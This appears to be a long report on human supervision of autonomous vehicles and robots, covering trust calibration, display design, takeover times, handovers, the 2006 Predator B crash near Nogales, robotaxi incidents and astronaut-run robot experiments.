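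A supervisor who skips the check when the machine fails in 1% of runs is making a sensible choice. The machine still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs, and anyone who looks only at that failure may call her complacent. To judge her fairly, an investigator has to weigh the failure she missed against all the checks she would have needed to catch it. The rule works only for losses that people can reasonably express in minutes, not for injuries or deaths.

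The rule also becomes much more useful when the supervisor knows where the failures happen. Say the machine fails 10 times in 1,000 runs, a rate of 1%, but 8 of those failures come in the 100 runs in murky water. Assuming that a failure she catches costs nothing further, her options are:

| What she checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
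| Every run | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Only runs in murky water | 500 | 1,800 | 2,300 |

She would check nothing if she knew only the average failure rate. Knowing about the murky water cuts the total by more than half, even though the machine hasn't improved.

A supervisor who stops checking clear-water runs also stops learning about them. She could check one in twenty at random, which would take 225 minutes over the 900 runs. Those 45 checks would probably find nothing, but if a software update raised the failure rate in clear water to 5%, they would have an 84% chance of catching at least one failure.

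### Why distance makes trust harder to match

All of this assumes that the supervisor knows roughly how often the machine fails, and working at a distance makes that hard to learn.

The first difficulty is that she may see few results. To be 95% confident that a machine's failure rate is below the 1.25% break-even point, she needs about 240 runs in a row without a failure. A factory robot that does a job every minute could complete that many in four hours, but a team that runs one survey a week would need more than four and a half years. A shorter record is easy to overrate, since a machine that fails in 2% of its runs has a 36% chance of completing 50 without a failure.

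Results also come late. The Autosub 3 team waited weeks to learn why their vehicle had gone astray. By the time a supervisor hears how a run ended, she may have approved several more on the same mistaken assumption and forgotten why she approved the first. If engineers have updated the software in the meantime, the result applies to a version no longer in use.

A remote supervisor sees a biased sample of what the machine does. An operator in a shared pool who sees robotaxis only when they request help may come to think they drive worse than they do. With a survey vehicle, the bias can go the other way. A supervisor who looks only at the pictures the vehicle has marked as damage sees every false alarm and none of the damage it missed. She may conclude that it is too cautious and ask the engineers to make it less sensitive, even though it is already missing cracks.

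Past results are only one basis for trust. Lee and See call them performance, and add process (how the machine works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A distant supervisor can learn about both before the first run. If she knows that a vehicle works out its position by measuring its speed over the seabed, she can expect errors where the seabed is out of range. Lee and See also note that trust tends to be more stable when it has several bases. A supervisor who knows only that the last 50 runs went well has no other reason to trust the machine when the 51st fails, and may go from trusting it completely to not trusting it at all.

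### How trust rises and falls

Supervisors also differ in how they react to the same results. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, tracked 51 people as each supervised a simulated ring of robots searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. The supervisors could widen the ring to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably, and they also did subtractions during the search. They reported whenever their trust rose or fell, and each report counted as a change of 5 percentage points. The simulation paused after 45 seconds without a report.

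The researchers then fitted an equation to each person's reports. In simplified form, it is

next trust = A × present trust + B × recent performance + a constant

Recent performance is how fast the robots have lately been finding survivors, compared with a benchmark from the whole session. The equation uses different values for good and bad periods, so it can describe someone who loses trust faster than she gains it. The researchers sampled the robots' progress only when it had changed noticeably, to imitate a link that sends only occasional updates.

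People's trust followed three patterns. In the largest group, 59.2%, trust carried over about equally in good and bad spells, and the researchers called these people ambivalent. Another 32.6% were pessimistic, or quick to lose trust and slow to regain it. About 8% were optimistic, or slow to lose trust and quick to regain it. These percentages fit 49 people rather than 51. Predictions based on a person's group had a smaller worst-case error than predictions from one equation for everyone, so the differences between people seem to be real.

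The group labels are less well supported. The researchers grouped people by A, which is how far their trust carried over from one moment to the next. For the pessimistic group, the fitted value of B was negative, as though better searching slightly reduced their trust. The study also tracked changes in trust but did not test whether trust matched what the robots could do. Williams and colleagues hope that a robot could eventually estimate its supervisor's trust and guide it to an appropriate level. The robot would need an accurate estimate of its own ability, because a robot that overrated itself would raise its supervisor's trust when doubt was justified.

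Calibration also depends on how well the supervisor judges her own ability, since she should step in only if she is likely to do better than the machine. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested this with 27 people: 11 novices, 11 with some background in robotics or AI, and five with substantial experience. Each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could help it once per tunnel by setting a point for it to drive to. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behavior until they stepped in. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot would have covered with that help.

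Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, usually at an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. More experienced people gave it time to free itself. The robot covered significantly more ground with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, where the robot had little trouble until near the end, it did better with no human help.

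Nineteen of the participants also rated their confidence in their own interventions out of 10. The average was 7.0 for novices, 4.2 for the intermediate group and 6.8 for experienced participants. Novices were about as confident as experienced participants, although the novices' interventions helped much less. The intermediate group may have been less confident because they knew enough to notice how much could go wrong.

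These results are tentative. The study had only five experienced participants, and its statistical analysis of the interventions appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Each run also ended as soon as the participant stepped in, so participants could not learn from the outcome. This limit was artificial, but a supervisor who hands a car back and moves on to the next request faces much the same one.

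Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. This approach would suit people who step in too early, provided the robot can detect when it is stuck.

Kalluri (2026), *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated both the people and the robots, so its results show what follows from its assumptions, not how real supervisors behave. Each team had five people and five robots and worked for about 33 simulated hours. Programmed rules adjusted each person's trust after the robots succeeded, failed or sent a message. Kalluri ran each scenario 50 times.

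Kalluri set initial trust at 70 out of 100 in the scenario with the worst robots, which were 40% reliable, and at 20 in the one with the best, which were 90% reliable. The scenario with the worst robots ended with the highest trust, 73, although only 33% of tasks succeeded. The one with the best robots ended with the lowest trust, 38, despite having the highest success rate, 64%. Trust rose by about 3 points with the worst robots and 18 with the best, so the final gap reflects the different starting points. If real people behave like the simulated ones, a first impression can outlast a good deal of evidence.

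Kalluri also varied transparency, or how much the robots revealed about what they were doing. Transparency accounted for 17% of the variation in trust and 3% of the variation in task success, while reliability accounted for 35% of the variation in trust and 93% of the variation in task success. These differences largely resulted from the program's design, because it used reliability to decide whether a robot succeeded and transparency to adjust how people responded. Kalluri compared eight influences on trust with results from human studies, and four fell within the expected range.

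### When a better display improves judgement

Real displays can have the same fault, changing how people feel about a machine without helping them tell good decisions from bad. An invented example shows how to spot this fault. A machine proposes 100 plans, 90 good and 10 bad, and the supervisor accepts or rejects each one.

| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Correct decisions | Bad plans approved |
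|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 80% | 40% | 78 | 4 |
| Plan with a reassuring summary | 95% | 55% | 90 | 5.5 |
| Plan with its weak points marked | 90% | 20% | 89 | 2 |

The reassuring summary makes her approve both good and bad plans more often. Because most plans are good, her score rises from 78 to 90, which a designer could easily report as better judgement. When the display marks the weak points instead, her score is slightly lower, but she approves far fewer bad plans. That display is clearly better if a bad plan could mean losing the vehicle.

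A common proposal is to show the supervisor how confident the machine is. This can help only if the confidence figure separates the machine's good decisions from its bad ones. If a machine is right 90% of the time and always displays "90%", the figure is accurate but gives the supervisor no reason to treat one decision differently from another. Suppose instead that it displays "98%" for four decisions in five and "58%" for the rest, and that both figures are accurate. If the supervisor would be right 80% of the time on either kind, she can accept the high-confidence decisions and make the others herself, which raises overall accuracy to about 94%. But if the low-confidence decisions are hard for her too, and she gets only 60% of them right, overall accuracy barely rises above 90%.

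Results with real people are mixed. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), participants picked the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, with advice from software that was sometimes wrong. They used the advice more accurately when the display was more transparent, but information about the software's confidence did not help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI, cites medical research in which confidence scores improved diagnoses, but also notes that modern neural networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers. In the study's own data, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers.

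One likely reason is that an explanation may give people something to check, which a percentage doesn't. In a similar vehicle-choice task, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* used a display that showed how the software had weighted each vehicle's capabilities, alongside an alternative plan. A supervisor who knows that a storm is coming can reject the software's choice if she sees that it gave little weight to speed. She can't tell from "87% confident" alone whether the software took the storm into account.

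Explanations can also be risky, because transparency can make people more inclined to agree with advice in general, as Tatasciore and colleagues note. The reassuring summary in the table has this effect. The content of the explanation seems to matter, since *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. But people in a quiz can check that evidence against the question in front of them. A distant supervisor often can't, so an explanation such as "I stopped because of an object on the left" should come with the picture that shows the object.

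Language models make this more pressing because they can turn any set of readings into a clear, friendly sentence, and wording alone can affect whether people accept an answer. Lee and See describe research in which software that used phrases like "you should definitely do this" appealed more to dominant people, while "perhaps you should do this" appealed more to submissive ones, though neither phrase shows whether the advice is right. If a language model writes "the vehicle is on course" in the same assured tone for a reading from ten seconds ago and one from two hours ago, the supervisor can't tell how old the reading is, which is what they most need to know. Showing each reading and its age beside the sentence would reduce this problem.

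Explanations also take time to read. If one takes 20 seconds and a wrong decision wastes 10 minutes, it has to prevent a mistake in at least one decision in 30 to be worth reading. Few explanations will do that for a supervisor who already gets 95% of her decisions right, because they would have to prevent two-thirds of her mistakes. If a wrong decision wastes an hour, preventing one mistake in every 180 decisions is enough. The same explanation can therefore be a waste of time for a delivery robot at a kerb but worth reading before a vehicle goes under ice.

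Emergencies make the reading problem worse because the supervisor has the least time to read an explanation when she most needs one. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies related to autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. They propose a system that would estimate the supervisor's state and adjust what it explains and when, but a wrong estimate could hide something she needs. A simpler display would put the requested decision and the main reason for doubt on one line, such as "Continue under the ice? Position uncertain by 400 metres", and let her open the rest if she has time.

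## Prepare people to step in

Even when the request for help is clear, the supervisor may not have looked at the machine for an hour. She has to find out what is happening to it, decide what to do and check that her action worked. How long this takes depends heavily on whether the planner has given her practice, controls that are hard to misuse, and a record of what the machine has been doing.

### From the alert to the fix

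An intervention has seven steps. Suppose a supervisor looks after 20 delivery drones, and one of them reports an overheating motor.

| Step | What she does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the alert | It sounds the same as a routine one |
| Find the machine | Opens that drone's display | She opens the drone she dealt with last |
| Rebuild situation awareness | Checks where it is, what it carries and what lies below | The map is a minute old |
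| Diagnose | Works out whether the motor or its sensor has failed | She settles on the fault she saw last week |
| Choose | Picks a landing site | The nearest one is full of people |
| Act | Sends the command | The button does something else in this mode |
| Confirm | Watches the drone turn towards the site | She moves on as soon as she has pressed the button |

If the drone doesn't turn, she has to go back to diagnosis with less time than before.

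Few studies time all seven steps, but several time some of them. In the Australian search experiment, supervisors took more than a minute on average just to look at a robot's report. The best-known figures come from people in automated cars. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing was urgent. Half did so within about 4.5 seconds if they had been watching the road, or 6 seconds if they had been reading, but the slowest took almost 26. Taking the wheel is only the "act" step, and Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A remote supervisor starts out knowing less about the situation, since she has not been riding in the car.

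A designer who saw only the typical times might allow ten seconds for every takeover. If 5% of takeovers need longer and a fleet has 200 a day, that allowance is too short ten times a day. It is most likely to be too short when the scene is confusing, because people are slowest then. If an operator needs two seconds to notice the alert, two to find the machine and one to press the button, she has five seconds left for everything else. That may be enough to see whether a lane is clear but not to work out why an aircraft is losing height. If she is busy with another machine when the alert sounds, the ten seconds may pass before she starts.

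It is safer to set a separate time limit for each kind of request, based on slow answers rather than average ones. The planner also has to decide what the machine does when time runs out. If it stays where it is, it can wait for a slow supervisor, but if it continues with its own plan, it is acting as though she had approved.

### What a distant supervisor can't feel

A driver hears gravel under the tyres, feels the car tilt and sees a bicycle at the edge of her vision without having to look for any of them. A remote supervisor gets most of her information from screens, so she usually has to look at the right one at the right moment. She may have to switch cameras to see what is beside the vehicle.

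Mariners speak of "ship sense", a feel for how a vessel is moving and how it will respond. It comes from the motion of the deck, the vibration of the engines, the wind and the view from the bridge, and from years of handling ships. An officer on the bridge may slow down because she feels the ship slamming into the waves. On shore, she may see the effect of the same waves as a changing pitch reading, and she has to know which readings should worry her.

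Designers can restore some of the sensory cues that remote operators lose by adding microphones, wider views and vibration alarms. But an alarm sounds only when a reading crosses a limit someone thought to set, while an experienced officer may notice that something feels wrong before she knows what it is. A microphone in the engine room is cheap and might preserve more of that ability than another gauge would, if the link can carry the sound.

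### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected people who only monitor to lose the skill they need for taking over. Research on airline pilots partly supports her. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even among pilots who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. However, Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that how airline pilots handled the controls was linked to how much they had flown by hand very recently, so hand skills can fade too.

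For remote supervision, the loss of thinking skills is the more worrying result, because someone who advises a car never steers it but has to recognise what kind of trouble it is in. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills better if they stay mentally engaged while the automation flies. That is hard for a supervisor who spends only 30 seconds on each machine.

An operator may also have skills suited to a different machine. This can be more dangerous than having none, because she feels experienced, as a drone crash in Arizona shows.

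### The Predator crash near Nogales

Early on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the US border crashed in the desert near Nogales. It had a 20-metre wingspan and came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection owned the drone, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied its supervisor (the "pilot" in the investigation). The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the full sequence of events.

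The ground station had two almost identical consoles, one for flying the drone and the other for working its camera. Each had a lever whose function depended on what the console was being used for. On the flying console, the forward position let fuel reach the engine and the middle position cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and people normally left the lever there.

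The supervisor had just come back on duty at 3 am when the flying console froze. He moved to the camera console and transferred control to it without first matching its levers to the old ones. The camera lever was in the middle, so the transfer cut off the engine's fuel. The recordings show how little time he then had:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
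| 3:33:01 | A warning on the display shows that the engine has stopped |
| 3:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 3:35:03 | The ground station loses all data from the drone |

He noticed that the drone was losing height but didn't know that the engine had stopped, which anyone on board would probably have heard. A warning had sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant that the satellite link had dropped.

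The crew then switched off the ground transmitter to trigger the drone's lost-contact routine. The routine called for a climb to 15,000 feet, which was impossible without a working engine, and the drone sank below the ground antenna's line of sight. It had also turned off its satellite link to save battery power, and its automatic ignition could not work without that link.

The supervisor told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, which included a step to match the levers. The autopilot was holding the drone's height, speed and heading, so he probably had time to read the checklist. It also required pilots in both seats, and Customs and Border Protection said the technician should have stood in as the second pilot.

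But the setup made the error easy to make. The two levers looked alike, and the usual setting on one console was fatal on the other. The supervisor had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console has no lever that needs matching, and only 27 on the Predator B. His records showed no training in switching consoles, and he had not completed the modules on handovers. His informal approval to fly required an instructor in the room, but the instructor was in a hangar across the airfield. The log listed 16 console freezes in less than five months, with no causes given, so people had good reason to expect another switch under pressure.

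The official finding of cause cites the skipped checklist and the missing instructor, but not the lever. It lists the unresolved freezes, poor maintenance and weak oversight as contributing factors. Yet the first of the 22 recommendations in NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) is to modify the drone so that nobody can shut down the engine by accident. The second is to give urgent faults distinct warnings, in order of priority. Both would help a supervisor who forgets the checklist. For example, a console could block the transfer of control until its levers matched, and this would work equally reliably at any hour.

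### Practice for events that rarely happen

The NTSB also recommended training that makes pilots proficient in emergency procedures. No simulator for the Predator B existed before the crash, so the supervisor's five hours of training had all been on the real aircraft.

A large operation can have plenty of experience while its staff have very little. Suppose a certain emergency happens once a day somewhere in a fleet, and 210 people share the shifts. Each person would handle it about once every seven months.

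Practising on live machines maintains skills and gives people experience with the real controls, but every unnecessary takeover risks a mistake. If 200 supervisors each practise once a day and one takeover in 10,000 causes an accident, practice alone causes an accident about every 50 days. Live practice should therefore take place where mistakes do little harm, such as on a closed test track or in open water.

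Simulation suits remote work unusually well. An airline simulator has to imitate motion and the view through the windows, but a remote supervisor already works from screens, so a recording of a real request can look exactly like a new one. After answering it, she can see what happened, which she may never learn in her ordinary work. The simulator has to include the delays, frozen screens and missing data of real operations, so that supervisors also practise for equipment failures like those at Nogales.

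### Tesla's collisions under remote control

In three collisions that Tesla reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, a remote driver was in control of a robotaxi. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes them:

- In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour.
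- In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles an hour.
- In May 2026, a car stopped on a dead-end street in Houston. The remote driver took it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles an hour.

Lambert (2026) writes in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* that two more reports had brought the total to five by October.

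In each case, a remote driver steered the car into something. But remote drivers take over where the software could not continue, often in a tight or odd place, and they start from a standstill with no memory of how the car got there. Motorhead (2026), an independent commentator, analysed the NHTSA data in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* and found that in four of the five collisions the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. In the first two, the safety monitor was in the car with a direct view of the scene, but someone with only a video link took over the steering.

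These reports can't show how risky Tesla's remote driving is. Crash reports only cover collisions, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't measure the risk. That would require the number of remote drives, which Tesla doesn't publish. Five collisions in 50 drives would be alarming, but five in 50,000 might be acceptable. Motorhead also found no remote driver at the controls in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, as one would expect, since those companies' staff give advice and don't normally drive. This doesn't establish that advice is safer than remote driving, because bad advice can lead to a crash that the report attributes to the car, or to no crash at all.

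Limits on remote commands reduce the harm from a mistake. A slow car travels less far before a late command stops it, and at 2 miles an hour it hits with about a twentieth of the energy it would have at 9. Waymo's 2-mile-an-hour command for moving a stuck car also allows only fixed steering angles, so a supervisor can't turn the wheel too far, but there is no record of its use on the road to judge it by. The Houston collision also happened at 2 miles an hour. The low limit kept the damage minor but didn't help the driver see a stump in the grass.

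Tight limits also have drawbacks. A supervisor who can only creep forward may be unable to move a car out of a fire engine's way, and someone then has to drive out to it. A planner could instead keep the car's own obstacle detection and brakes active while a person steers, which might have stopped the cars in Austin before they hit the fence and the barricade.

### The wrong answer about the school bus

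The Waymo car that sent a query about a school bus in Austin did the difficult part correctly without help: the NTSB found from video that it was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the next lane, and a fourth passed before the supervisor wrongly answered "no".

It is still unclear why the supervisor misjudged a bus that had its signals on, in daylight and clear weather. Passing traffic may have made it seem that the bus was not loading. The Office of Senator Markey asks whether the supervisor had a US driving licence. Waymo does not require its overseas staff to have one, but this supervisor worked in Michigan, so a missing licence seems an unlikely explanation.

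The design let a one-word answer override a correct decision. A wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child, yet either answer alone seems to have been enough to decide what the car did. A better design would let one person keep the car stopped but require more evidence before it moved.

The incident was one of a series. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and that schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because a software defect could make them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping, and said it had finished installing the fix in November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles,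 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix.

The published accounts don't show how many of those incidents involved a supervisor. Retraining the staff in Michigan would not have prevented any in which the car passed the bus without asking anyone. If supervisors had a part in many of them, a software update would also have had to address the way cars ask for help. Investigators need both the car's log and a recording of the supervisor's screen to tell which incidents involved a supervisor.

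### Can a machine refuse bad advice?

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said its driving system can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". Markey's office says the school bus case casts doubt on these assurances.

It does, though only for advice about facts the car can't establish for itself. This car could reject advice, but it still acted on a wrong answer. The case doesn't show that Waymo's cars would obey an instruction to hit something.

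An invented calculation shows how a car could make better use of its own doubts. Suppose its software puts the chance that a bus is loading at 90%, and supervisors answer this question correctly 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 such requests:

- 900 involve a bus that is loading, and supervisors wrongly answer "no" to 18 of them.
- 100 involve a bus that is not loading, and supervisors correctly answer "no" to 98 of them.

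Of the 116 "no" answers, 18 are wrong, so after a "no" there is still about a 16% chance that the bus is loading. That is far too high for the car to drive past. A second "no" from another supervisor would bring the chance below 0.4% if the two made their mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same misleading picture can easily make the same mistake. The second person should at least get a different camera angle or a few more seconds of video.

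A refusal works better if it includes a reason. If a car displayed "red lights still flashing, please look again", the supervisor would have something to check, and checking would take only a few seconds. But a machine that refuses every command is no use when it is stuck, and its supervisor will learn to dismiss the refusals as she does false alarms. It makes sense to reserve them for decisions that could injure someone, where a needless delay is minor compared with the risk of injury.

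### Passing a machine to a colleague

Sometimes it is best for a supervisor to let a colleague step in. She may also have to hand over a machine because her shift has ended or she has too much to do. Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations* reports a NASA study of how such handoffs might work for large uncrewed cargo aircraft. In May 2022, 13 experts, including pilots, air traffic controllers and a dispatcher, discussed 25 invented scenarios online over eight days.

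The study assumed that different people would supervise an aircraft on the ground, near an airport and en route. Each supervisor would know the local weather and traffic well, but every flight would pass from one supervisor to another several times in the air.

For planned handovers, the experts wanted the new supervisor to sit near the old one and watch the flight before taking over. They suggested handing over at a quiet moment near the boundary between two areas of airspace, before the aircraft first contacts the next controller. Controllers already hand over crewed flights when they expect to give no immediate instructions, which gives the next controller time to read up. Some experts also proposed that both supervisors follow the flight for a while before and after the handover. Others objected that this would reduce the number of aircraft each supervisor could handle.

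An unplanned handover is harder because the supervisor who needs relief has little time to explain anything. The experts imagined software that would track everyone's workload and suggest colleagues with time to spare, who could review the flight before accepting it. They gave little support to keeping spare supervisors on standby, because the scheme was meant to use fewer people. The San Francisco blackout is a reason to doubt that choice, because a single event may keep everyone busy at once.

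The experts mostly preferred to keep the aircraft with the problem and hand over the healthy ones, since a healthy aircraft is quicker to explain. They made an exception for busy airspace. If a healthy aircraft is approaching a crowded airport while the one with the problem is cruising, it may be safer to hand over the one with the problem.

However, handing over healthy machines may bring little immediate relief. Suppose one of a supervisor's five aircraft needs all her attention for ten minutes, and each of the others needs one minute in that time. If each handover takes a minute, she spends four minutes on handovers to save four minutes of supervision. If software fills in the briefing and each handover takes her 15 seconds, she gains three minutes. Alternatively, she could keep all five aircraft and share tasks, for example by letting a colleague handle the radio. The experts raised this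 option but did not have time to explore it.

The briefing would cover position, height, speed, past and expected clearances, faults and nearby traffic. The pilots wanted software to fill in the list and a person to verify it. They also suggested that supervisors keep running notes on each flight to record what the instruments don't show, such as a request that someone has already refused twice. These are experienced pilots' opinions, and Wolter and Davikoff did not measure whether such handovers are faster or safer.

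Passing on context matters most for settings that have no effect until an emergency. At Nogales, the supervisor described his 3 am briefing as normal, with nothing changed. According to the NTSB, a colleague who set up the flight had programmed the drone to fly initially at 9,000 feet if it lost contact, although the procedure called for 15,000. The setting made no difference to a drone without engine power, but on another flight it could have sent the aircraft somewhere that neither its supervisor nor air traffic control expected. A handover note should therefore include what the machine will do if contact fails.

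The experts could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one supervisor to the other. A company can't settle the law, but it can prevent a situation where each supervisor thinks the other is in charge. It can do this by keeping the first supervisor in charge until the second has accepted the machine, and by showing on both screens who is in charge.

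## Plan supervision for small and isolated crews

A supervisor can hand a robot over to a colleague only if one is free. On a base with a crew of four, the robot's supervisor may also be the pilot, the geologist and the mechanic, and the other three have their own jobs. When she stops to free a stuck rover, she leaves other work undone. If she can't free it, there may be nobody within reach who knows more about it than she does. A crew on Mars would be the extreme case, because relief would be many months away and any reply from Earth would take 6 to 44 minutes.

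### Work that passes from Earth to the crew

NASA's Astrobee robots fly around inside the International Space Station. *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin' Justin* (Bauer, Köpken and colleagues, 2025) mentions that people on the ground can command them. When they do, ground staff spend time planning and watching so that the astronauts don't have to. A crew far from Earth would lose part of that help.

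Suppose a flying robot does a stock check that would take an astronaut 60 minutes. The station's crew spend 10 minutes clearing its path, so they save 50 minutes. People on the ground spend 40 minutes planning the route, 30 minutes watching the robot and 20 minutes going through its pictures.

Near Mars, people on Earth can still plan the route the day before and check the pictures afterwards, because neither job is urgent. But someone on board has to watch the robot, so the crew's share rises to 40 minutes and they save only 20. If they have moved the cargo since Earth made the plan and have to plan the route again themselves, their share rises to 80 minutes, which is 20 minutes more than doing the stock check by hand.

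The net-time calculation can therefore change sign even if the robot stays the same. To find out whether it will, a planner can list everything ground staff now do for the robot and mark the tasks that can't wait for a reply, since the crew will have to take those over.

### Astronauts supervising robots on Earth

Since 2009, astronauts on the ISS have commanded robots on Earth as though from orbit around the Moon or Mars. The two main series of experiments on this kind of supervision have been METERON, a project of the European Space Agency (ESA) and its partners, and its successor Surface Avatar, led by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Schmaus, Leidner and colleagues (2019) also review the earlier Canadian and American tests in *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin*.

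| Experiment | Astronauts and session time | What the robots did |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar-EXPLORE, 2009 | One, for 3 hours | A rover looked for unusually warm or cold spots |
| Surface Telerobotics, 2013 | Three, for 3.5 hours each | A rover surveyed a site, set up a radio telescope and inspected it |
| SUPVIS Justin (METERON), 2017–18 | Five, over three 4-hour sessions | A humanoid robot inspected, cleaned and assembled equipment |
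| Surface Avatar, 2023 | One, for 2 hours | Three robots unloaded a lander, installed a sensor and surveyed the ground |
| Surface Avatar, 2024 | Two, over two days | Robots collected and stored rock samples |
| Surface Avatar, 2025 | One | Four robots explored and fetched sample containers |

In SUPVIS Justin, five astronauts on the space station each used a tablet to command Rollin' Justin, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base, in a mock solar farm in Germany. They tapped an object in the robot's camera picture and chose from a short list of actions, such as cleaning a solar panel, and the robot worked out the movements. Lii, Riecke and colleagues (2018), in *The Robot as an Avatar or Co-worker*, report that the astronauts completed every task, though some had little time to spare because of the station's strict timetable. The astronauts found the system easy to use and not mentally demanding.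 All five thought one person could manage a large team of robots this way, but each had commanded only one.

Direct control was more tiring. In the KONTUR-2 experiment, cosmonauts moved a similar robot with a joystick that let them feel what it touched. Lii and colleagues say people can do this for only 20 to 30 minutes before their performance drops. The cosmonauts' sessions lasted about ten minutes, too short to test that limit.

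SUPVIS Justin was easy to use partly because people on the ground were helping. Rollin' Justin could combine objects and actions in so many ways that a full list of commands would have overwhelmed the astronaut. Schmaus and colleagues explain that mission control set filters to remove commands the astronaut didn't need, and updated the on-screen hints. With this guidance, astronauts managed tasks they had never trained for. A crew on Mars would need filters set in advance, and if something broke unexpectedly, those filters might hide the command needed to fix it.

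The first session, in August 2017, also tested how untrained crew members would perform. Paolo Nespoli conducted it with two NASA colleagues who had never practised with the tablet. They completed some of the tasks without difficulty, with help from Nespoli and staff on the ground, according to IEEE Spectrum's *ISS Astronauts Operating Remote Robots Show Future of Planetary Exploration*. Over the whole experiment, trained astronauts were noticeably faster. One person can therefore teach the rest of a small crew, but a planner should train at least two in case the teacher falls ill.

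Leidner (2017), one of the researchers, wrote that the system ran better and better "from the second protocol onward", which suggests some trouble with the first set of tasks. Some astronauts found command names ambiguous and asked for optional descriptions. All of them wanted a wider range of control, from handing over a whole mission to moving the robot's hand themselves.

Surface Avatar offered more of that choice. In 2023, Frank Rubio finished all his tasks with three robots within the two-hour test, according to DLR (2023). In 2024, two astronauts switched between controlling the robots directly and giving them tasks. DLR's *Surface Avatar* reports that picking up and handling rocks took most of the session.

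In July 2025, astronaut Jonny Kim told a four-legged robot called Spot to find sample containers and bring them to a transfer point, then turned to Rollin' Justin, which carried them to a lander. DLR (2025) says the two robots worked autonomously, leaving Kim free for the next tasks. ESA's *Training robots from space* (2025) also describes Spot as autonomous, but says Kim guided Rollin' Justin with a mixture of direct control and pre-set commands. The difference matters to a planner because steering a robot takes up time that an astronaut could spend on other tasks.

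Kim and the others could also send questions to ground control, over a link with a round-trip latency of about 0.8 seconds. The 2025 session used an AI chatbot, NealAI, to help with questions, according to heise online's *NASA astronaut on ISS controls robot in German "Mars" environment*. A chatbot on board could answer immediately even at Mars, but the crew would have no expert nearby to spot a wrong answer.

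These experiments show that astronauts can supervise capable robots for a few hours. They are weaker evidence of how much crew time a robot saves, because session lengths leave out training and the work of the engineers in Germany. The astronauts also had time set aside for the robots. Schmaus and colleagues report that the astronauts switched quickly from other tasks to the tablet several times, helped by a panel that always showed the current goal. But no one relied on the robot for power or air, or had to choose between attending to it and fixing a failing pump.

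Even in a dedicated session, an astronaut can lose track of a rover's situation. In NASA's 2013 tests, each astronaut had full situation awareness more than 67% of the time, according to *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017). Their picture of the rover's situation may have been incomplete for up to a third of the time.

### Solving faults without an expert

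Rollin' Justin sometimes can't find a way to carry out the astronaut's command. The object may be out of reach, something may be in the way, or the robot's estimate of where things are may be wrong. Its head may also face a different way from its body, which confuses anyone looking through its camera. The robot then stays still and reports the failure, and the astronaut has to find out why it happened.

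In *Cosmic Troubleshooting* (2024), Filthaut, Murray-Rust and colleagues tested whether seeing a robot from outside, as in many video games, would help people diagnose its faults. They showed 42 people with backgrounds such as engineering, science and health screenshots of 12 faults. Those who saw the robot's own camera view identified the cause 55% of the time, and those who saw the outside view 83%. The share of harmful or time-wasting responses was also lower with the outside view (11%, compared with 22%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

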